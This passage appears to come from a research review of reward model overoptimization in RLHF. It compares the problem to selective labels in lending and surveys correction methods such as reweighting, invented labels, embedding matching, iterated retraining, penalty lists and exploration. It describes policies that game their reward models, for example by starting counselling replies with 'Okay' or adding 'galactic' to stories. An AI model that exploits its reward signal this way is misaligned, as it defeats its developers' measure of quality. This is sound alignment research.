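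More labels of the same kind did help. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance, and beyond that they improved steadily. Using four times as many comparisons was much better than making four passes through the same ones, which was no better than making one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the amount of data. A policy picks its answers at random, so a larger sample contains rarer ones. A bank with a strict cut-off learns much less from extra loans, because none go to applicants below the cut-off.

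A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's choices used in place of the true reward.

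### Reweighting the old judgements

Developers could collect new judgements as the policy changes, but several groups have tried to manage without them. Ackermann and colleagues used importance weighting, which lenders use to make accepted applicants stand in for refused ones. Their judge, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, labelled about 278,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy. Training then went as follows:

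1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs, and train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
2. Calculate how much more or less likely the new policy is to write each labelled answer, and refit the reward model with weights based on those ratios.
3. Train the policy against the refitted model, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy instead of the original one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

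The table gives win rates, the share of prompts where the judge scored the policy's answer above a reference answer. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Task and model | Standard RLHF | Reweighted, three stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1 | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5 | 80.5% | 89.6% |
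| Summaries, Pythia 2.8 | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9 | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot answers, Pythia 1 | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot answers, Qwen 1.5 | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chatbot answers. The largest gain, 28 percentage points, is partly due to a weak baseline, since standard RLHF did worse with the 2.8-billion-parameter model than with the 1-billion-parameter one. A method that trains directly on comparisons reached 64.8% with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The first row averages three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run.

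The weights may explain little of this improvement. Full importance weights would have let a few pairs dominate the data, so Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratios and then raised them to the power 0.001. This limits any pair's weight to about 0.2% above normal. A pair that the new policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to write than the old one still gets about 90% of the normal weight. The refitted reward model therefore learns from almost the same data as the first. Larger exponents, up to 0.03, gave no consistent improvement.

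A test that changed one part of the method at a time supports the same conclusion. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method raised it to 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain came from letting the policy move further from where it started. The other third may come from the weights, or just from retraining. A newly trained reward model could make slightly different mistakes, so a policy that had exploited the old ones would lose its advantage. Ackermann and colleagues did not try retraining without weights, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

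They did use full weights in a toy problem where each action was a point in a square. Standard training stalled, while the reweighted version came close to the best policy in three rounds. But the starting policy spread its actions over the whole square, so every region had labels to reweight.

### Labels that no judge gave

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) created synthetic labels for a policy's unjudged answers, much as bias-aware self-learning does for refused applicants. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with standard RLHF on 10,000 labelled instructions, then used the trained policy to create more labels.

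For each new instruction, the policy writes ten answers and another program groups them by meaning. If one group contains at least half of the answers, the method labels its highest-scoring answer as preferred and a random answer from outside the group as rejected. Otherwise it skips the instruction. The reward model then retrains on both the real and the invented labels, and the policy trains again from its starting point.

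The judges, commercial language models prompted to imitate people, compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The win rate rose from 46.8% to 50.2%. When people supplied the labels and judged the results, it rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. With 805 test instructions, chance alone typically moves a win rate by nearly 2 percentage points, so some of these gains could be luck. The method also did better on two smaller test sets. But when Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of it for comparison, it did worse than standard RLHF in three of four settings.

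The invented labels matched the simulated judge's choices only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Labels from the reward model's own ranking of two answers matched 56% of the time. The win rate after retraining on those labels was 48.9%, above the original 46.8%, although Hand and Henley's argument suggests that a model's own scores contain no new information about quality. Chance could produce a difference of about this size.

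Like the lending method, this one labels only the highest-confidence cases, but here confidence means that the policy keeps giving the same answer. If nine of the ten answers share a mistake and the tenth is right, the method labels the tenth as worse. The policy may then avoid correct but unusual answers even more. The method also tends to skip creative or subjective instructions, because answers to them vary. The preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the labels may also have taught the reward model to favour longer answers.

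### Making new outputs resemble labelled ones

Lang and colleagues also tested a version that invents no labels and uses the unjudged answers only to change how the reward model represents text internally. It raised the simulated win rate from 46.8% to 49.1%. DIAL, a method from Wu and Choudhury's (2025) *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, takes this approach further.

A reward model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates a score from that list. DIAL adds a critic, which learns to measure the distance between the embeddings of labelled and unlabelled texts. The reward model learns to reduce that distance while still predicting the judges' preferences on the labelled texts. If it succeeds, any rule it learned for scoring labelled texts should also apply to unlabelled ones.

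Wu and Choudhury tested this with a 2-billion-parameter model on four kinds of transfer. They also trained reward models on real labels for the new texts, to show what results a developer could expect from paying for judgements.

| Labelled texts → new texts | Labelled texts only | DIAL | Real labels for the new texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
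| Formal posts → ordinary internet posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| 10 safety examples → the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of arguments → whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The first three rows show accuracy at predicting preferences, and the last shows how well the model's ranking of essays correlates with human grades. DIAL did as well as real labels when the new texts were translations of the same kind of discussion. For essays it closed only about 14% of the gap, and a simpler method did slightly better. In the lending simulations, bias-aware self-learning recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by missing outcomes. DIAL closed a much larger share of the gap than that on the translations and a somewhat smaller share on the essays.

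Only one of these tests involves a policy that changes during training. It used 227 prompts that test whether a language model refuses harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process, or complies with harmful ones. After each round of policy training, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers. The true reward rose faster than under standard RLHF, and the policy did better on prompts held out of training. These results are encouraging, but the dataset is small and covers a narrow question.

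The theory behind DIAL also shows what it has to assume. Wu and Choudhury derive the bound

$$\text{error on new texts} \;\le\; \text{error on labelled texts} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W$$

where *W* is the distance between the two sets of texts and *K* limits how quickly the reward can change from one text to a similar one. The bound has no term for the possibility that people want different things from the two kinds of text. Yet the critic only checks whether the two sets overlap. It would be equally satisfied if the good new answers landed on top of the bad labelled ones.

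In Wu and Choudhury's example, the labelled task is to find the one vegetable in a list of fruit, and the new task is to find the one fruit in a list of vegetables. A reward model could make the two sets of embeddings match and still learn the rule "not fruit", which is always right in the first task and always wrong in the second. They suggest using more varied unlabelled data to make such shortcuts harder to learn. Like the lending method that assumes one bell curve for good applicants and another for bad ones, DIAL gets information from unlabelled cases only if its assumption about the groups is correct.

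### Keeping the policy where the labels are

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) present behaviour-supported policy optimisation, which trains the policy to avoid answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, even when the reward model scores them highly. The method does not try to improve the reward model's scores for these unfamiliar answers.

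Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Dai and colleagues train the reward model to predict the next token of the labelled answers as well as to score whole answers. While the policy trains, if it writes a token to which the reward model gives a probability below about 1 in 10,000, the training algorithm treats that token as unsupported and assigns a very low value to continuing from it. Supported tokens keep their usual values, whereas a KL penalty discourages every change from the starting policy.

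The researchers first tested whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores. They collected answers from standard RLHF runs, paired each with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt, and checked whether the reward model ranked the two answers in the same order as the simulated judge.

| Run | Accuracy on supported answers | Accuracy on unsupported answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
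| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Accuracy on supported answers was about the same as on the ordinary test set. A developer who relied on that test set would therefore have expected about 75% accuracy, but accuracy was about 60% on a growing share of the policy's answers. Of the results in these simulations, this is the closest to the finding in lending that tests on accepted applicants overstate how good a credit score is.

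In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter judge labelled 30,000 pairs, three sizes of reward model learned from them, and a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against each one. The true reward eventually fell under standard RLHF, but under the new method it kept rising for all three sizes and ended higher than with a KL penalty or with several reward models combined. Another test used GPT-4o in place of the simulated judge. The standard policy beat its starting point in 50.8% of comparisons after 79 training steps and in 46.8% after 158. The policy trained with the new method did so in 57.5% and 61.5%.

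Dai and colleagues prove that their method converges on the policy that the reward model rates highest among those using only supported tokens. An overrated answer in ordinary wording therefore remains overrated. An answer can also pass the check without resembling anything in the data. If each of its 100 tokens had a predicted probability of 1%, the whole answer would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. The check may therefore catch odd wording more reliably than a new idea expressed in common phrases.

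Some of the gains in these simulations are much larger than those in lending, where the best correction at Monedo raised the AUC from .798 to .817. One likely reason is that a policy is trained to raise the reward model's score, so removing one mistake it has learned to exploit can change most of what it writes, while a slightly better credit score mostly changes decisions about borderline applicants. Better knowledge of unlabelled answers also contributed little to the largest gains. Behaviour-supported optimisation avoids those answers, and much of the benefit in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments came from changing the KL penalty.

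### Answers that have no labels at all

The earlier example of four answers shows what these methods can and can't repair. Labellers had never seen C, a bad answer with a high score, or D, an excellent answer with a low one. The table shows what each method would probably do if the policy started writing C but never wrote D.

| Method | Overrated answer C | Underrated answer D |
| --- | --- | --- |
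| Reweighting | No direct effect, because no labelled pair contains C | No direct effect, for the same reason |
| Invented labels | Labels C as preferred once most samples agree with it | Has no sample of D to label, and would probably reject a lone one |
| Matching embeddings | Scores C like the labelled answers it comes to resemble | Could raise D's score if it shares features with good labelled answers |
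| Staying near the labels | Blocks C if its wording is unsupported | Blocks D if its wording is unsupported |

Only matching embeddings could plausibly raise D's score, and this depends on people valuing the same features in D as in the labelled answers. Even then, the policy would have to try D before it could benefit. Staying near the labels protects best against C, but it can make the policy avoid D permanently.

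None of the four groups measured how many good answers their policies had stopped writing. The usual measure is the average true reward of the answers the policy writes, which can rise even as rare excellent answers disappear. Ackermann and colleagues came closest by counting how many different meanings appeared among 20 answers to the same prompt. The count fell from 11.9 under standard RLHF to 11.3 after three stages of their method. This suggests a small loss of variety, but the count doesn't measure whether the lost answers were good.

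A simulation could answer that question, because a simulated judge can score any text. Researchers could have other models write answers that the policy avoids, score them with the judge, and count how many score higher than the policy's usual answer.

### What a simulated judge leaves out

In most of these experiments, the judge that labels the training data also measures the true reward, so its judgements are correct by definition. In the earlier example of answers with faulty calculations, people approved 70% of answers when only 40% were good. A simulation whose judge made the same mistake would record 70% as the true reward, and training the policy to write more such answers would count as progress. These simulations can therefore show the effects of a reward model failing to copy its judge, but not the effects of the judge's own mistakes.

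A simulated judge is also more consistent than people. The judge in Gao and colleagues' experiments always chose the answer it scored higher, however small the difference. Dai and colleagues accept that human preferences vary more, and in one experiment they added 15% noise to the labels. Every method did worse, but their own method still did best. However, random errors mostly cancel out as the data grows, unlike errors that occur because most people miss the same fault.

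The judge's quirks also count as quality in these simulations. In one example from Ackermann and colleagues, the task was to summarise a post by someone whose dog had eaten chocolate. The judge scored the human-written summary −12.7 and a trained model's summary higher, at −9.75. The model's summary contained the sentence "She's not acting like she's acting normally", although the post said the dog seemed fine. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting they care more about the judge's score than about what people would prefer.

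Tests with other judges are somewhat reassuring. The reweighting method also beat standard RLHF, by 70.4% to 57.0%, when a small GPT-4.1 model supplied the labels and judged the results. Lang and colleagues' comparison with human judges favoured their method too, though by a smaller margin than the comparison with simulated judges. But simulated and human judges can disagree widely about a model's quality. In the same study, GPT-4 beat the reference model 79.0% of the time according to the simulated judges and 69.8% according to people.

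A better simulation would use one judge to label the answers and another to measure the true reward. For example, the labels could come from a judge that can't check calculations, and the true reward from a program that can. Researchers could then see whether a repair makes the policy more accurate or only better at winning the first judge's approval.

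## Simulations in which the reward model is retrained on new outputs

Part of the argument for iterated RLHF comes from two 2024 studies, which found that a policy often learns more from its own latest answers than from a fixed set of old ones. In both studies, though, a model trained on old judgements scored the new answers, so the training included no new evidence about their quality.

### New answers without new judgements

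Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared two ways of using one set of labelled pairs. An offline policy trained directly on the pairs, while an online policy kept generating new pairs, and a preference model trained on the original pairs labelled the better output in each. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policy usually did better according to a simulated judge, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Both kinds of policy eventually overoptimised.

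Tang and colleagues tested whether the online policy won only because it trained on a wider range of answers. They saved every pair it had trained on and gave the same pairs to another policy in shuffled order. On three of the four datasets the shuffled pairs hardly helped, so timing seems to matter as well as the range of answers. A comparison is probably most useful while the policy is still likely to write the two answers. But with a simpler training method that only imitates the winner of each pair, shuffled pairs worked about as well as fresh ones.

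The preference model never changed, and its accuracy fell as the policy's answers became less like the ones it had learned from. Liu and colleagues compare this kind of shift to the feedback loops in adaptive data analysis, where analysts choose later analyses based on earlier results.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, examined when fresh answers help. In one task, the best answer was the shortest possible, which the starting policy seldom produced. In another, the best length was the starting policy's usual one. Sampling from the policy more often improved results in the first task and made little difference in the second.

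Fresh samples helped most where good answers were rare, but this may not extend to behaviour that a policy avoids, because length is an easy case. The policy can shorten its answers a little at a time, and the reward model's score rises at each step. In the earlier example with four answers, however, the excellent answer D had a score of −2, so fresh samples scored by that reward model would only teach the policy to write D less often.

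### Four rounds of new judgements

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did retrain the reward model. Their simulated judge had 7 billion parameters and their policy 410 million. Most of their reward models had 70 million, and some had 160 million. They ran four rounds, each with these steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the judge picks the better one.
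2. A new reward model, which always starts from the same checkpoint, trains on these comparisons, with or without those from earlier rounds.
3. A policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could move far from where they started. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive true reward even at high KL divergence. The gap between the learned score and the true reward shrank over successive rounds, but the gains levelled off after the third.

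Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every version. Average scores showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the judge's, the two moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round.

### More judgements or more kinds of answer

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. By the fourth round they differed as follows.

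| Training data | Comparisons | Which policies wrote the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest only | 1,000 | The policy from round three |
| Equal-size sample | 1,000 | The starting policy and those from rounds one to three, in equal shares |
| Everything | 4,000 | The same four policies |

Keeping all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The equal-size sample, which has as many comparisons as the newest-only set but includes older behaviour, did only slightly better than that set. It did clearly worse than the full set, which has the same mix of behaviour but four times as many comparisons. Most of the benefit of keeping old judgements therefore seems to have come from having more judgements in total.

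That may be because 1,000 comparisons is very few. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Their setup was different, but Wolf and colleagues may have had so few comparisons that almost any extra label helped. A developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons would probably gain less from adding more, so the variety of old behaviour could matter relatively more.

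The newest-only set also gives the clearest evidence that fresh judgements help. In round four it was no larger than the training set in round one, yet the policy no longer collapsed. The main difference was that the answers came from a policy that had already been trained against a reward model, so the judgements covered some of the behaviour that such training produces.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) gives a similar reason to keep some older data. It describes a method that updates a policy and a reward model in turn. It reports that retraining the reward model only on new comparisons between versions of the policy made that model slightly worse, and that the policy declined less.

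Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, for example by averaging their scores or taking the lowest score. At 70 million parameters, combining them did not clearly improve on using the newest reward model alone. At 160 million, averaging and taking the lowest score both gave results close to those from keeping all the data.

All of these versions are limited because the 8,000 answers the judge received over four rounds all came from the starting policy or policies descended from it.

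### Restarting the policy

In the runs described so far, the policy restarted from its original state each round. When Wolf and colleagues let it continue from the previous round instead, it overoptimised again in round two. Its average true reward then stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, although the reward model was still learning from new judgements. Restarted policies with the same kind of training data improved every round.

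A compromise that started each round partway between the previous round's starting and finishing points improved on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the continued policies to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers became less varied. This would also make the judgements less useful, because if a policy writes nearly the same bad answer twice, the judge's choice between the two gives little information about what a good answer would look like. The policy may also have almost stopped writing the good answers that could have helped it recover.

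Restarting brings back whatever the starting policy could write, including good answers that the last round of training had removed. Those answers are still missing from the reward model's new data, because the judge compares answers from the trained policy, before the restart. An answer that the starting policy writes 1% of the time and the trained policies never write would appear about 20 times among the 2,000 answers in round one and not at all afterwards. Keeping the old judgements would preserve those 20 cases, which the newest-only set would lose. Restarting also makes each policy repeat earlier progress and limits it to what one round of training can achieve.

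Wolf and colleagues connect their results to performative prediction, the theory that Valdrighi and colleagues applied to lending. A stable reward model, meaning one that retraining would leave unchanged, would not be overoptimised. But repeated retraining may not reach one, because small changes in the reward model can cause large changes in the policy that reinforcement learning produces. Even a stable reward model could be badly wrong about answers that the policy avoids, such as D.

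### Policies that drift despite retraining

Gauthier and colleagues, who derived the steering term described earlier, ran experiments in which retraining the reward model did not keep the policy directed at true quality. In the main experiment, the policy chooses a point in a ten-dimensional space. True quality has a single peak of 10 and falls to about 4.5 at a distance of two from it. The reward model is a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 training steps against the reward model and then produces five new points, which are labeled with their true quality. The reward model then trains on the latest 50 points.

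The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. When Gauthier and colleagues added a simplified version of the steering term, the policy reached the peak. That version uses the true quality of each point, which a developer wouldn't know.

They then varied the reward model's size and memory under ordinary retraining, with five runs of each version.

| Units in each layer | Labels kept | Result |
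| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | Latest 1, 50 or 500 | No consistent protection from a longer memory |
| 32 | All, eventually 20,000 | Policy comes close to the peak |
| 256 | Latest 50 | Drift largely disappears |

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that collapse is most likely when the reward model has too little capacity to represent true quality. Capacity clearly matters in these simulations, which compare a network of about 69,000 parameters with one of about 1,400. But the smaller network also guided the policy close to the peak when it kept every label, which suggests that it could represent quality well enough. With only 50 labels, it may have performed poorly because it fitted the latest points and forgot the rest.

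The data also covered a very narrow range. The standard deviation of the policy's random variation started at 0.1 in each dimension and shrank to 0.001, so fifty recent points would mostly lie close to the policy's current position or along the short path that led there.

A second experiment used a reward model that really was too simple. Only three of 50 dimensions affected true quality, and the reward model was a weighted sum of all 50. The ordinary policy kept moving further along the irrelevant dimensions, and its true quality fell while the learned score stayed high.

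### A correction tested on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also tried the correction on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and the training program selected one. Ordinary RLHF selected the answer with the highest reward score, while the corrected versions first added an estimate of the steering term to each score. The program then trained the policy to imitate the selected answer, and trained the reward model on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of the original model.

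One version of the correction used extra judgements from the simulated judge to measure how overconfident the reward model was. The other estimated this from how the reward model's scores had changed at its last update, so it needed no extra judgements. A larger language model then compared the trained policies on 817 questions designed to test truthfulness.

| Comparison | Wins for the corrected policy | Wins for ordinary RLHF | Ties |
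| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction that consults the judge | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction without the judge | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first result is large, but the choice of judge makes it hard to interpret. The judge was the frozen copy of the original model, and it rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. Using this judge therefore favours answers that were likely under the original model, much as a KL penalty does, so some of the benefit may have come from keeping the policy close to its starting point.

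The second result is more relevant to a real developer but much weaker. The paper gives a one-sided p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Both figures reflect only the variation between questions. Each method had a single training run, so another run could have changed the result. The paper also compares trained policies only with each other, so it doesn't show whether ordinary RLHF made the model worse than it was at the start.

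The estimate that needs no judge matched the direction of the reward model's real error in about 93% of 3,649 cases when the policy wrote the answers. It has not been tested on answers outside the policy's samples, which are a harder case.

The reward model in this test also had very little capacity to learn. To reduce computation, Gauthier and colleagues froze all of it except the final layer, so new judgements could change how it weighted its existing features but not add new ones.

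### Why retraining helped in one study and failed in the other

The two studies seem to disagree about whether retraining works, but their setups differed in several ways at once.

| | Wolf and colleagues, best version | Gauthier and colleagues, small network that drifted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | A pretrained language model with 70 million parameters | A network with about 1,400 parameters |
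| Labels kept | All four rounds | The latest ten rounds out of 4,000 |
| Reward model in each round | Restarts from one checkpoint | Continues |
| Policy in each round | Restarts | Continues |
| True quality | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then falls |

When either team made its setup more like the other's, their results became more alike. Wolf and colleagues let the policy continue, and it failed to recover. Gauthier and colleagues enlarged the reward model or kept all the labels, and most of the drift went away.

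Restarting the policy may make up for a short memory, since in Wolf and colleagues' experiments keeping only the newest 1,000 comparisons still prevented collapse when the policy was restarted. A restarted policy is trained on the corrected scores before it has learned the old exploit. A policy that continues training is already writing exploitative answers when their scores fall, and it can switch directly to similar answers that the reward model still overrates. Gauthier and colleagues never restarted the policy in their ablations, so their results don't show whether restarts would have helped the small network.

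Capacity and memory also depend on each other. In the earlier example of answer length, quality was 6*y* − *y*², where *y* is the length in hundreds of words, so the best length was 300 words. Suppose the policy has moved from 300 to 400 and then 500 words, and the developer has the same number of labels at each length. The table shows what two kinds of reward model would learn.

| Reward model | Labels at 500 words only | Labels at 300, 400 and 500 words |
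| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a fixed amount per word | 1 point per 100 words, so answers get longer | 1.68 points per 100 words, so answers get longer |
| Can also learn a curve of this shape | Many curves fit, some with a peak at 300 words and others with a peak at 750 | Only the true curve fits, and the policy returns to 300 words |

Keeping old labels makes the simple reward model's results worse. If the policy lengthens its answers by 100 words a round, it stops at 600 words when the developer uses only the newest labels. When the developer keeps all the labels, the policy reaches 800 words before shorter answers score higher. The more flexible reward model finds the right length, but only with labels from answers of more than one length. A developer who sees retraining fail would therefore need to know whether the labels cover too few lengths or the reward model is too simple before deciding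 to store more data or train a larger reward model.

### Penalties for exploited patterns

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores while the policy trains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on replying to patients as a counsellor and on writing short stories. The policy was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, much larger than those in the other experiments.

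Every five training steps, a separate language model, the proposer, reads 32 recent answers along with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above average and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every training answer against the list, and each penalty that applies takes half a point off the reward:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,n_t(x,y)$$

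Here *r*<sub>RM</sub> is the reward model's score and *n*<sub>t</sub> is the number of penalties on the list at step *t* that apply to answer *y*. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled answer triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues measured quality with outside benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score near the end |
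| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties raised the best result and prevented most of the later decline. The same language model proposed the faults and judged the benchmark, so it might have favoured a policy trained to avoid those faults. Two other judges rated the same counselling conversations and found differences at least as large.

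Some of the habits were easy to spot. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Over 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns the proposer had found in that task.

Many of these patterns would be hard to correct with ordinary comparisons. One reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, so a judge comparing two replies to one patient has no reason to object to it. The problem is how often the policy does it, which neither a single comparison nor a reward model that scores one reply at a time can measure. Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy on multi-turn conversations, where the reward model could see earlier replies, but benchmark scores still fell while reward scores rose.

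They then tried to repair the reward model itself by retraining it on the original 30,000 or so pairs plus about 15,000 new ones. Each new pair had a highly scored reply that triggered no penalty and a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. A new policy exploited the retrained reward model too, mostly in new ways.

This result is weaker evidence against retraining than it may seem, because the new labels came from the penalties and the old reward model's scores, with no new human judgements. Choosing only replies that the old reward model scored highly could also have passed its other mistakes on to the new one. There was also only one round of retraining, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw improvement over three.

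The reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. That test would not have shown a developer that the old reward model rewarded 20 bad habits, or that the new one would reward different ones. Crook and Banasik's lender had a similar problem when it tested its score only on accepted applicants.

The proposer can find only patterns that the policy already produces, as Baldo and colleagues acknowledge. Those patterns must also be common enough, because the proposer reads two answers to each of 16 prompts and must find a pattern under at least two of the prompts. If a pattern occurs at random in 10% of answers, a single reading will include enough examples about 84% of the time. If it occurs in 1% of answers, that falls to about 4%. A run has about 40 readings, so the proposer would probably have a chance to catch a persistent 1% pattern eventually, but the policy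 could be learning from it in the meantime. In the counselling run with penalties, replies that began with "Okay" spread just as they had in the run without penalties, until one of the penalties covered that habit.

The method also has no direct way to raise a score that is too low. The proposer's instructions limit it to reporting faults in highly scored answers. An underrated answer can still benefit indirectly, because training compares each answer with 15 others to the same prompt. If those 15 all trigger a penalty and the underrated answer doesn't, its advantage over the group average rises by about 0.47 points. This can happen only if the policy writes the answer at least once.

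## Experiments that add outputs the policy would not choose

Retraining and penalties can help an underrated answer only if the policy writes it. A lender with the same problem can approve some applicants whom its score would refuse, as Monedo did for the random sample that Kozodoi and colleagues used. The equivalent in policy training is exploration, which means deliberately producing outputs that the current policy or reward model does not favour, to learn their value. This is the opposite of keeping the policy near answers that people have already judged.

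### How a fixed cut-off can trap a lender

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that a lender can stay stuck with a cut-off that is too strict if its retraining method changes a decision only when the model makes mistakes on its training data. If everyone the lender accepts repays, the data contain no mistakes, so the lender never starts accepting anyone it used to refuse.

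Many methods do extrapolate below the cut-off, and their results depend on how strict the lender was at the start. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated a new bank that needs at least 70% of its loans repaid. The bank first lends using a cut-off on FICO scores, the standard US credit scores. It then fits a logistic regression to the repayment data and lends according to that model. They sampled 10,000 scores for each starting cut-off. Cut-offs of 650 or higher produced models that made essentially useless decisions, while lower cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal ones.

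Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. The lender can then use importance weighting, so that an approved applicant who had a 5% chance of approval counts as 20 people. Only some of the decisions need to be random. One of their rules accepts all applicants whose score *s* is zero or more, and accepts the rest with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 27% for a score of −1, 5% for −3 and 0.7% for −5.

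Kilbertus and colleagues tested such rules on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida. The simulated decision was whether to release someone on parole, and the outcome was rearrest within two years. A fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring rules soon overtook it. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, they were also ahead on total results since the start, despite their slower start. The test treated the people on record as the whole population, although Kilbertus and colleagues note that these records probably had selective labels too.

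Random decisions about people raise fairness objections even when they are profitable. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, point out that two applicants with the same features could get different decisions, which may break non-discrimination law. They consider exploring more where the model is less certain, partly because lenders often have less data on groups they used to exclude. The fairness objection mostly doesn't apply to reward modelling, because a language model's answers have no right to equal treatment, but someone still has to read the bad answers.

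### Optimistic labels for loan applicants

Random approval also wastes money on applicants who are clearly bad risks. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, try to explore more selectively. In their version of the problem, a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 1 and a refusal earns nothing. Their method, called PLOT, accepts the whole first batch of applicants and then handles each later batch as follows:

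1. Train a model on the real outcomes of everyone accepted so far.
2. Take the new applicants whom this model would refuse, and pick some of them at random.
3. Add the chosen applicants to the data as if they had repaid, and train a copy of the model on the result.
4. Accept every applicant in the batch to whom the copy gives at least a 50% chance of repayment.
5. Record the real outcomes of those accepted, and discard the invented labels.

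One invented repayment barely changes the prediction if the data already contain many similar people who defaulted, so the lender still refuses. If the data contain nobody similar, the invented repayment can be enough to make the lender accept. When someone accepted by mistake defaults, that real default is added to the data and makes the lender less likely to repeat the mistake.

PLOT was three to five times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. It matched or beat the alternatives on three datasets, none of which contained loan data. The tasks were to identify people with high incomes, customers who responded to marketing, and images of the digit 5.

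*Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (Gal, Singh and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with more runs and found that PLOT only tied with an established method. It also measured the drawbacks of a very optimistic model. The paper's model matched its internal representation of accepted applicants to that of all applicants, much as DIAL does for labelled and unlabelled texts. The table converts the paper's average rates on the income data into counts for 100 applicants, of whom 24 are good.

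| Model | Accepted | Good applicants accepted | Bad applicants accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on accepted applicants | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Matched to all applicants | 66 | 20 | 46 |

The optimistic model accepts six more good applicants but also 42 more bad ones. Gal and colleagues therefore used it only to choose which refused applicants should get PLOT's invented labels. This combination had the lowest losses on all three datasets they plotted.

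A developer could try something similar on answers the policy has written but nobody has judged. Exploration can reach answers the policy avoids only by changing what the policy writes.

### Exploratory Preference Optimization, step by step

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) adds an exploration bonus to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem to get an implicit reward from the policy. An answer *y* has a higher implicit reward if the trained policy π writes it more often than the starting policy π_ref does, so β log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) can replace the reward score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

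The algorithm, XPO, repeats four steps:

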